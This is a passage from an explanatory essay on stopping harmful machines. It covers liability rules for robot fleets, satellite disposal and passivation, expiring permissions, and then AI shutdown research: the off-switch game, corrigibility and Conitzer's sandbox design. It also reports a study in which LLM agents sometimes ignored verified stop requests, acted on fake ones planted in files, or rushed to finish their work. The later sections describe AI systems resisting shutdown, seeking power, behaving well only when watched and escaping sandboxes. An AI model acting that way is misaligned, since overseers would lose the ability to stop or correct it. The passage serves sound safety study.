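| The same, plus a 50 per cent chance of a $12,000 daily fine | $650 | Stop |
| Strict liability, with 90 per cent of claims succeeding | $1,800 | Stop |
| Strict liability, but the operator has only $20,000 | $360 | Keep running |
| Compulsory insurance at a fixed yearly premium | $0 | Keep running |
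| Compulsory insurance, repriced once the insurer learns of the fault | At least $1,800 | Stop |

A daily fine suits this problem because it grows with each day of delay. It can also be small, since any cost to the operator above $100 an hour changes the decision. The fines in the AI Kill Switch Act, up to $2 million a day according to Reason, would far exceed that even if the company thought it had only a 1 per cent chance of paying. But a regulator can fine only the faults it knows about, so heavy fines also give the operator a reason to hide them.

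Lemley and Casey suggested strict liability, a no-fault approach. In *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021) explain that carelessness is hard to prove because it depends on what the company could have foreseen, and autonomous systems can surprise the people who build them. In South Korea in 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a situation its designers may never have considered.

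Smart and colleagues quote four reasons that the law professor David Vladeck gives for strict liability. Strict liability compensates people who did nothing wrong, lets companies spread the cost through their prices, avoids expensive arguments about fault, and may encourage innovation by being predictable. The table suggests a fifth reason, that a company facing the full cost has more incentive to stop a machine it knows is faulty.

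Strict liability has little effect on an operator that cannot pay. An operator with $20,000 can lose no more than that, however large the damage. Compulsory insurance protects the victim but can weaken the operator's incentive to shut the system off. Once the operator has paid a fixed premium for the year, another hour of dangerous running costs it nothing extra. Economists call this *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the cost. Insurers could reduce it by requiring operators to report serious faults immediately and charging a higher premium until the fault is fixed. If an operator hid a fault, the insurer could pay the victim and then recover the money from the operator.

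A forced stop and a staged stop differ little financially. At $500 an hour, two minutes spent pulling over are worth about $17 to the whole fleet. Operators gain more by waiting for a run-down or restarting early.

A company may also lose its operating permit. Suppose the permit is worth $5 million in future profit, and one accident in 20 leads the city to withdraw it. That adds 0.02 × 0.05 × $5 million = $5,000 to the hourly cost of carrying on, far more than any liability in the table. The threat is weaker for a company that plans to retire its machines soon, because it has little future profit to lose.

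### Satellites near the end of their lives

An old satellite can be very profitable. The operator has already paid to build and launch it, so each extra month brings in income at little cost. But the satellite is using up the propellant that the operator needs to dispose of it.

At the end of its mission, a geostationary satellite should climb to a *graveyard orbit*, out of the way of working satellites. The climb uses about as much propellant as holding position for three months. An operator who skipped the climb could stay in service and earn income for about three more months, but other operators would face a higher risk of collision.

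The American television company Dish had promised to raise its satellite EchoStar-7 by 300 kilometres. According to the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, Dish expected to begin the final manoeuvres in May 2022. That February the company found that very little propellant was left, and it could raise the satellite by only about 122 kilometres.

An international guideline sets the minimum climb, in kilometres, as

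235 + 1,000 × *C* × *A*/*m*

where *C* measures how strongly sunlight pushes on the satellite, *A* is its cross-section in square metres and *m* is its mass in kilograms without propellant. A satellite with *C* = 1.5 and *A*/*m* = 0.04 would need to climb 295 kilometres. EchoStar-7 got only about halfway to the fixed part of the formula.

Dish admitted liability and agreed to pay $150,000, according to Via Satellite's *FCC Fines Dish $150,000 for Failed Deorbit* (2023). If a satellite earned $1 million a month, the fine would be less than five days' income. Dish's share price also fell by about 4 per cent, a loss of around $100 million in market value, though other factors may have contributed. Dish had to improve the way it tracks propellant, which suggests that it misjudged how much was left rather than knowingly spending its reserve. Even so, a larger penalty would give operators a reason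 to keep a bigger margin for such errors.

In low orbit, below 2,000 kilometres, the thin upper atmosphere slows satellites until they fall and mostly burn up. This natural run-down can take centuries from the higher orbits. The international guideline allows a satellite to stay up for at most 25 years after its mission. In 2022 the FCC shortened its own limit to five years, having concluded that leaving satellites to come down over decades was no longer sustainable. When the rule took effect, it required satellites that come down through uncontrolled re-entry to do so as soon as practicable, and no later than five years after the mission ended (Federal Register, 2024).

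The five-year disposal period starts only when the mission ends, and the operator largely decides when that is. A company that keeps an ageing satellite in service for another three years also postpones the disposal deadline by three years, and the satellite becomes more likely to break down in a way that makes disposal impossible.

The table uses the European Space Agency's estimates of how many satellites meet each limit, among those in low orbit whose missions have ended since 2020 (ESA, 2026).

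| Mass of satellite | Down within 25 years | Down within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 92% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 88% | 67% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 92% | 88% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 57% | 40% |

Most of the lighter satellites complied largely because of their orbits. Nearly all those under 10 kilograms were already low enough to fall in time without a disposal manoeuvre. Designers and operators had ensured compliance when they chose the orbit, so nobody had to give up income later.

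The heaviest satellites have the worst record of leaving orbit, although they can cause the most debris. About 39 per cent of them were in orbits lasting more than 25 years, and their operators did not try to move them out. Operators tried to move another 4 per cent, but the attempts failed or fell short. Some of the 39 per cent may have broken down before their operators could act, and others may have had no engine, so these figures do not show how many operators chose to leave a satellite behind.

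Geostationary operators have a better record. Over the past decade, they tried to dispose of 85 to 100 per cent of the satellites due for disposal each year, and in most years succeeded with 70 to 90 per cent. One likely reason is that they all depend on the same narrow ring, so a company that litters it endangers its own other satellites.

Lawsuits are unlikely to replace disposal rules. A collision may happen decades after the operator last earned income from the satellite, and ESA cannot trace some of the debris it tracks to the event that produced it. In the delivery fleet example, this is like reducing the chance of having to pay to almost zero.

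Regulators could instead hold a deposit. In July 2026 the FCC adopted a rule requiring some companies that want to share certain frequencies to post a $10 million bond, according to its *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026). The bond shrinks as the company deploys its satellites and reaches zero once 90 per cent are deployed. It is meant to deter companies from reserving frequencies for satellites they never launch. If a regulator returned a bond only after a satellite's disposal, the operator would have a financial reason to save the last of the propellant for that purpose.

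### Draining a satellite before leaving it

A satellite still holds stored energy after it is switched off. Leftover propellant can explode, and so can a battery that overcharges or short-circuits. *Passivation* means draining that energy at the end of the mission, for example by venting the tanks, discharging the batteries and disconnecting them from the solar panels. It is an irreversible run-down that the operator carries out while the satellite still responds to commands.

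ESA counts 661 confirmed break-ups in orbit up to the end of 2025. In the past ten years, propulsion systems caused 43 per cent of break-ups, and electrical faults, mostly in batteries, caused nearly 8 per cent. Some rocket makers reduced the problem decades ago. Delta rockets began burning off their leftover propellant in 1981, and Ariane's makers introduced passivation in 1990.

An operator gains almost nothing by passivating a satellite that has stopped earning, and can easily skip it without being caught. ESA cannot reliably tell from its tracking data whether a satellite has been drained, so the compliance figures above leave passivation out. A satellite that came down within five years could count as compliant even if its tanks stayed full the whole time. To reward passivation, a regulator would have to require operators to hand over the satellite's own records before switching off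 its radio.

### What designers have to provide

A company can comply with a duty to fit a kill switch by fitting one that works on the day of inspection. If the duty ended at the sale, the designer may lose nothing when the switch fails three years later because of a weak battery and a poor signal. Thierer's fear that companies will meet a minimum standard and do no more applies especially here, because a customer choosing between two robots can rarely tell which has the more reliable switch.

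Space engineers have a better form of rule. ESA's *SDM compliance evolution* sets out a requirement that a spacecraft have at least a 90 per cent probability of successful passivation through the end of its life. The minimum rises to 95 per cent in the geostationary region and in low orbits from which the spacecraft would take more than 25 years to fall. A similar rule for pavement robots could require a 95 per cent chance that a stop command works after three years of use. The company could check this with practice stops, but passivation can't be practised because a satellite can go through it only once.

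Fitting an off switch can add to the danger. The Soviet Union's Oko satellites, which watched for missile launches, each carried an explosive charge to destroy the satellite if it malfunctioned. ESA notes that control of the charge was reportedly unreliable, and it lists the resulting break-ups as accidents. The design would have met any rule requiring a means of destruction, but it also produced debris.

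Smart and colleagues offer a way to divide the blame when a switch fails. They argue that designers often cannot control exactly what an autonomous system will do, but can control how well they test it and how clearly they explain its limits. A designer would therefore be at fault for never testing the stop command with a weak battery, or for knowing that it failed in the cold and not telling the operator. An operator who received that warning and ignored it would have a much weaker case against the designer.

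### Renewals that nobody considers

Under a duty of expiry, a machine stops unless someone acts to keep it running, so an operator can't leave it on through neglect. This should help most with old machines, because otherwise there may never be a day when anyone has to ask whether they are still safe.

An obvious objection is that owners will renew permissions automatically. Some will have to, because a thousand robots on ten-minute permissions need 144,000 renewals a day, too many for staff to consider individually. Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites, originally made them last 90 days partly to encourage automatic renewal, and never intended the short limit to make a person reconsider the website each time.

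Owners may also disable the limit. VentureBeat describes a proposal to give AI models an expiry date because their predictions get worse as the world changes. Andre Fu, a researcher at the University of Toronto, asked how anyone could prevent users from removing the limit from a model they had downloaded. He also expected the extra cost and inconvenience to put developers off. In one version of the proposal, expiry would trigger retraining automatically, so the model could keep running without anyone deciding that it should.

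These objections are strong against a limit inside software the owner controls, but weaker when someone else enforces the limit, as when a bank refuses an expired login. Automatic renewal can also be useful if it depends on a test the machine might fail. For example, a robot's ten-minute permission could renew only if its range sensor had passed a check that morning and no collision report was open. A named employee would then decide what to do about robots that failed, and would review each of the others perhaps every six months.

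Regulators face the same trade-off. Under the FCC's new rules, most satellite licences last 20 years unless the applicant asks for a shorter term. Geostationary licences previously lasted 15 years, and operators could then request five more, according to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026). The change saves paperwork, and the FCC may always have granted the extension anyway. But the regulator loses a chance to ask about propellant and failing parts as a satellite ages.

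### Whether a built-in ending encourages use

Critics fear that self-deactivating mines encourage armies to lay more of them. If they are right, this is another case of moral hazard, because the timer makes laying mines easier to justify while civilians bear the remaining danger.

Supporters can reply that each mine with a timer does much less harm. Suppose an ordinary mine does a fifth of its harm to civilians during the fighting and the rest afterwards, and a perfect timer prevents all the later harm. An army could then lay nearly five times as many mines and still harm fewer civilians than before. Timers are imperfect, so the real figure would be lower, but an army would still have to lay many more mines to cancel out the benefit.

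The reply works only if the army would otherwise have laid ordinary mines. If a ban or public opposition would have kept it from laying any, every injury from a temporary mine is an extra one. The American policy change of 2020 gives the critics some support, because officials defended it by citing how reliably the mines would become inactive. That shows that a timer can help a government justify mines, but not that soldiers then laid more of them.

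Growth in the number of satellites can outweigh improvements in their disposal. ESA (2026) reports that more satellites now come down as planned, helped by the shift to a five-year limit. But companies and governments launched more than 4,000 satellites and other payloads in 2025, and ESA's index of the long-term strain on Earth's orbits rose from about 4 to 50 in one year. Bringing satellites down also moves some of the danger to the ground, where parts that survive re-entry can hit people, although the risk to any individual remains very low. Cheap launches and demand for internet access probably explain the growth better than disposal rules do. A regulator that relies on built-in endings should monitor the total number of machines as well as the behaviour of each one.

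### Reluctance to press the switch

The employee who has to stop a machine has personal incentives to leave it running. Suppose she suspects that the delivery fleet is faulty. If she stops it, she will have to write a report and may have to explain the lost income. If she lets it run for another hour, there is a 98 per cent chance that nothing will happen and nobody will ask. A rule that requires a long report every time someone uses the switch strengthens her incentive to wait.

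There seem to be few good counts of how often factory workers hesitate before pressing an emergency stop, but there is evidence from similar decisions. In July 1988 an explosion set fire to Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and 167 people died. Two neighbouring platforms that shared its pipelines kept producing oil after the fire started. The manager of the Claymore platform had the authority to shut down but consulted managers on shore, and about an hour passed before production stopped. The public inquiry criticised the delay. He was an experienced manager and hesitated even though he could see the fire, but the cost of halting production and uncertainty about what was happening may have influenced him more than fear of blame.

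Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and try again if their approach is unstable. The Flight Safety Foundation has found that they do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Many airlines promise not to punish pilots for abandoning a landing, so fear of blame can't be the whole explanation. Most unstable approaches end safely, which probably teaches crews that carrying on is fine.

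Managers can still influence whether workers use a stop control. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a problem can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if nobody fixes the problem in time. When Toyota and General Motors reopened a factory in Fremont, California, in 1984, they rehired many workers whose former managers had told them never to stop the line. The workers used the cord, and quality improved sharply. But much else about the factory changed at the same time, and most pulls concerned defects in cars rather than danger to people.

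Operators are less likely to avoid using the switch if the duty to report depends on the harm or the alert rather than on the shutdown. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have to report an incident whether or not it had stopped the system, so it could not avoid the report by leaving the system running. It could still delay the report by not looking closely for incidents, so the regulator would need another way to learn of them, such as complaints from the public.

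### Measuring which rule changes behaviour

To compare these rules, a regulator would need to know how long operators take to stop a machine after an alert, including alerts that turn out to be false. If the average time fell after the regulator introduced a daily fine, the fine might be working. But if the number of recorded alerts also fell, operators might instead be leaving some alerts unrecorded.

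The most useful figure for expiry is the share of renewals refused. If a company renews 10,000 permissions and refuses none, its machines may all be in excellent condition, or nobody may be checking them. An inspector could find out which by including a few machines with known faults among those up for renewal. For kill switches, the regulator could order unannounced practice stops and publish each company's failure rate, which would also give customers a reason to prefer a reliable design. Counting how many machines companies deploy, and how long they keep them past their intended life, would show whether built-in endings encourage more use.

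A regulator could introduce a rule in some cities a year before others and compare the change in each group. This would separate the effect of the rule from improvements that were happening anyway, as long as companies did not move their worst robots to the cities without the rule.

The five-year satellite limit offers a rougher test. Researchers could compare satellites licensed in the United States with similar ones licensed in countries that kept the 25-year limit. They should focus on satellites over 1,000 kilograms outside the large constellations, because many smaller ones would have come down in time under either rule. They would need roughly 100 satellites in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 40 to 60 per cent. Gathering that many could take years, especially since ESA normally waits for a full calendar year without manoeuvres before it counts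 a satellite's mission as over.

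## Whether the machine itself has reasons to avoid being stopped

The people who run a harmful machine may have reasons to keep it running, and the machine may too, if its software plans ahead to achieve a goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off first, so a plan that keeps it running is more likely to succeed. The robot has a reason to stay on only in this sense, which doesn't require a fear of death or an instinct for survival.

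A land mine and Galaxy 15 have no reason to avoid being stopped, because they do not plan. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Off-Switch Game* that an AI system could have such a reason without anyone programming it in, because staying on is a useful step towards almost any goal, though some people doubt this. Their argument assumes a system that picks whichever action scores best on its goal. Neth (2025) accepts in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously works like that. Only experiments can show how far current AI agents behave this way.

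### What the machine would have a reason to do

A system that could be switched off has a reason to prevent it. Leaving the system to run down avoids that problem but gives it a reason to find more power. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, notes that money helps with so many goals that systems built for different purposes could all end up seeking it. He isn't writing about run-down, but power and repairs are useful in the same way. If a robot's goal is to make as many deliveries as possible and it has enough charge for 12, it can make more by finding a charger. A self-funding agent would have a similar reason to earn more than it spends.

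A switch affects the system's plans only if somebody is likely to use it, whereas a falling battery affects any plan that would outlast the charge. Looking for power is also harder to recognise as a problem than tampering with a switch, because a healthy robot is supposed to return to its dock. An operator who chooses to wait should therefore first ensure that the system can't recharge, earn money or get repairs.

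If a system's permission to run expires, the system has a reason to get it renewed, for example by behaving well whenever the person who grants renewals is watching. A designer can weaken this reason by giving the goal the same deadline as the permission. A robot that scores only for deliveries made before 6 p.m. gains nothing by running later, though it still has a reason to avoid being stopped at 4 p.m.

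If a system is working against its operator, stopping it in stages gives it more time to do so, and some stages may depend on its cooperation. An operator who suspects a system of working against them should cut off its access first, then have someone other than the system do the cleanup.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a robot would leave its switch alone if it were unsure what people wanted. In their game, the robot is considering an action and has three choices:

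- act without giving the human a chance to stop it;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but only the human knows how good the action would be.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, and she always allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting is better because her decision gives the robot information it didn't have.

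Real people make mistakes. If the human judges wrongly with probability *e*, she stops some good actions and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general version in which she may be better at spotting good actions than bad ones.

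The limit of 0.4 is also the chance that the action is bad. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, waiting is better as long as the human is wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted alone. A robot that is 95 per cent sure the action is good would wait only for a human who is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. A robot that is completely sure would not wait for anyone who ever makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the human is fallible, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

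The robot has more reason to wait when the possible loss is larger. If the bad outcome is −100 instead of −10, the robot that is 95 per cent sure would wait for a human who is wrong up to about a third of the time. A designer could therefore make a robot more willing to wait by weighting injuries heavily in its goal.

More waiting is not always better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also find that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies does less useful work, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

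### Where the result fails

The result depends on several assumptions, including that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that the robot may do better not to wait for the human's decision, even when the human is perfectly rational.

In their example, a woman asks an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer has the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two its deletion code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

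| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, her best policy is to say yes only when she has the new system, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs code for the old system without asking, and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best plan for both of them, the assistant therefore acts without permission half the time.

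Telling her which code the assistant has would solve the problem, because she could then make every decision herself. But Garber and colleagues show that if the human gets only some of the missing information, the best plan can be for the machine to ask less often. The remote employee of a robot company, who can see the pavement but not the range sensor's readings, may be in this position.

Another assumption is that the robot correctly learns what the human wants. Neth describes an assistant that is 90 per cent sure its user would like a certain hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always accurate. But her answer might be misleading, for instance because she mishears the question or doesn't admit what she really wants. If the chance of that is more than about 1.2 per cent, the assistant does better to book without asking.

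This matters because the game was meant to spare designers from having to specify a goal exactly. Neth argues that they would instead have to get the system's starting beliefs right, which is presumably just as hard. Those beliefs are especially doubtful after an accident. A robot with a faulty range sensor may assign a very high probability to the path being clear, and so have little reason to wait for a person who can see that the path is blocked.

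The result can also fail in these cases:

- Asking takes time or money. Garber and colleagues cite work showing that the result needs human feedback to be free.
- The robot can learn what people want in some other way. It might then prevent a shutdown, gather the information and decide for itself, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.
- The robot gives extra weight to the worst outcome, or isn't sure it will reason correctly from what it learns. Neth shows that such a robot may sometimes do better by avoiding information.
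- The designer has given the robot the wrong idea of what is good for people. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagine a system that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure which drugs work best and willing to learn, but it would still have a reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

### Making a system indifferent to shutdown

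Soares and colleagues call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with people who try to correct it or switch it off, even though its goal would normally give it a reason to resist. One way to remove that reason is to make the system score equally well whether or not anyone presses the off button.

Suppose an agent expects to score 10 if it carries on working. If shutting down scores 0, it has a reason to prevent a press. If shutting down scores 20, it has a reason to cause one. At exactly 10 it gains nothing either way. The score it expects from working will change over time, so Soares and colleagues examine a correction that changes with it:

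correction = score expected if nobody presses the button − score expected from shutting down

The agent's score for shutting down includes a correction. The agent still shuts down after the button is pressed, because by then nothing it does can change the correction.

Unfortunately, this also makes the agent indifferent to whether the button works. One of their examples is an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose it can write a careful version, which halts the machines safely when somebody presses the button, or a quick version, which ignores the button but saves a little time. With invented scores, the choice looks like this:

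| | Careful version | Quick version |
|---|---|---|
| Score if nobody presses the button | 100 | 101 |
| Score for shutting down, before the correction | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | +100 | +1,101 |
| Score for shutting down, after the correction | 100 | 101 |

The agent chooses the quick version because it scores higher whether or not anyone presses the button, now that the correction has cancelled the whole penalty for a dangerous stop. When someone presses the button, the agent shuts down and the machines keep going. A pavement robot that was indifferent to being stopped would likewise have no reason to report a failing stop radio, or to keep enough charge to reach the kerb.

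The correction also makes the agent plan as if nobody will press the button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, an average of 5. If it can arrange for the button to be pressed whenever the coin lands tails, it counts only the heads case, and its expected score rises to 10. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent could take wild gambles and have itself shut down whenever they failed.

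Even with a better correction, the designer would still have to define what counts as shutting down. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all its machines immediately could endanger people nearby, but taking the building apart first could require part of the agent to keep running for days. Designers of staged stops face the same problem with much simpler machines.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that the difficulty is widespread. Agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the shutdown button being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. He has since proposed dropping the usual condition that an agent can rank any two outcomes. His agent would have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. A robot of this kind would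 prefer 20 deliveries in two hours to 10 in two hours, but would have no preference between 10 in two hours and 30 in six.

Such a robot should have no reason to give up deliveries to run for longer, whether it would be stopped by a switch, an expiry or a flat battery. It might still neglect its switch, since a working switch mainly affects how long it runs. But a designer could try to make it prefer a two-hour run that ends at the kerb to one that ends on a crossing, which would give it a reason to prepare an orderly stop.

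### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, an idea that the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had already explored. Its secondary goal would be to do useful work. A system too weak to shut itself down would do that work, and one powerful enough to be dangerous would switch itself off.

His design has two sandboxes, one inside the other. The AI works in the inner sandbox, which its designers deliberately make weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the AI escape. A simple, reliable off button is just outside it. The outer sandbox surrounds the button and is as strong as the designers can make it. If they are worried that the AI will gain unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a web page that shuts the AI down when it visits. An AI with that access could then achieve its primary goal immediately by visiting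 the page.

The shutdown has to be quick, because an AI that could shut itself down but delayed might use the time to make major changes in the world to protect its plan. The shutdown also has to be orderly, because an AI could otherwise shut itself down by destroying everything around it, or could first create other powerful systems to make sure it stayed off.

Soares and colleagues pointed out a danger in rewarding shutdown too highly. A system that can't reach its own button has a reason to make people press it, and may do harm to get them to. Operators who always shut off harmful systems immediately would then be rewarding the harm. Conitzer's design deals with part of the problem, since any dangerous ability to manipulate people should also be enough to get the system out of the inner sandbox, but causing harm may take less skill than getting out.

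Conitzer himself raises several objections to the design. The designers have to foresee every dangerous ability, and progress has to be gradual enough to give a warning. Suppose systems become dangerous at an ability level of 100 and can leave the inner sandbox at 60. The design works if developers test a system at 80 and it shuts itself down, but not if they jump from 50 to 110. The AI might also finish its secondary goal first, because training had taught it to complete every task. People might also come to depend on a system that worked for years before it found the way out.

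Conitzer also worries that after a shutdown, operators who want their useful system back will take the easiest route and restart it with a stronger inner sandbox. If they keep doing this, escaping the sandbox will eventually be harder for the system than doing something dangerous, and the failsafe will no longer work. He thinks a restart might make sense if people first studied what had happened and learned enough to be comfortable proceeding. Competition would tempt operators to skip that study, so a regulator could require an outside review before any restart.

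### How current agents respond to a request to stop

In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, inserted stop requests into recordings of agents working on software and asked seven models to respond. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections and inserted six different requests at ten points in each recording, for 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator.

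The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, and in 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. They failed to comply in 1.4 per cent of tests on SWE-chat, which contains real developers' sessions. The last column of the table comes from a smaller set of tests without the signature check.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check |
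|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% | 23.0% |

Most of the models nearly always agreed to stop, though none did in every test. The signature check seems to make a large difference. Without it, an agent has no way to tell an operator's request from a forged one, so carrying on may be sensible caution. Biyani and colleagues also planted fake requests in files the agents read. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes and Grok for 15, while Qwen ignored them all. An operator who wants agents to obey real requests and ignore fake ones therefore needs to give them a way to check.

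Caution doesn't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine, compared with 25 and 11 per cent on the other two collections. Some responses put the task first or explained that the work was nearly finished, as we would expect from Russell's argument. But training that rewards finished work could produce the same responses without the system planning to stay on. About half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real cause.

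The tests may underestimate the problem. They measure what a model does once a request arrives, so a model that had kept its operator from sending one would count as compliant. They also cover only goals given to the model for the task, not any it might have picked up in training. And models may behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models, acting as judges, easily identified the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts as tests, but rated the SWE-chat ones about as test-like as records of real use. SWE-chat may therefore be the best guide to ordinary software work.

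At the SWE-chat rate, an operator who sent 1,000 stop requests could expect about 14 agents not to comply. An agent's agreement to stop also doesn't prove that its process has ended, because software faults can let work continue after a successful cancellation. An operator should therefore cut off a harmful agent's access from outside rather than rely on its agreement.

### Expiry instead of a command

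Five of the six requests in *ShutdownMod* were orders to stop, including the ones about a schedule and a budget. The sixth was only a notice that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. None shows what an agent would do if nobody told it to stop but it knew that its permission would lapse at noon.

The responses to the budget request suggest that an agent might hurry to finish its work before an expiry, which would not mean disobeying anyone. The request was a message that the agent had used 95 per cent of its allowance and had to stop immediately. In the tests without a signature check, it produced the most non-compliance, at 21 per cent on SWE-bench and 31 per cent on Terminal-Bench. In the main tests, Kimi responded to one such request with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

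Hurrying may be harmless if the agent is correcting a spelling mistake, but not if it is moving money and starts skipping checks. It is also unclear whether an agent near its expiry would ask for more time, seek other resources, or leave its work so that somebody else could take it over. The answers could differ for an agent that is running out of money, because it may be able to keep running longer by earning more.

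Researchers could test this by giving the same task to four groups of agents. One group would know when its permission expires, and a second would have the same expiry time but not know it. A third would receive a command to stop at that moment, and a fourth would have a budget that runs out at about that time. They could then compare the mistakes each group made in its last few minutes, its requests for more time or money, and the work it left half-finished. If agents that knew the expiry time made more mistakes, operators would have a reason to hide it, but an agent that doesn't know when it will stop can't prepare to stop safely.
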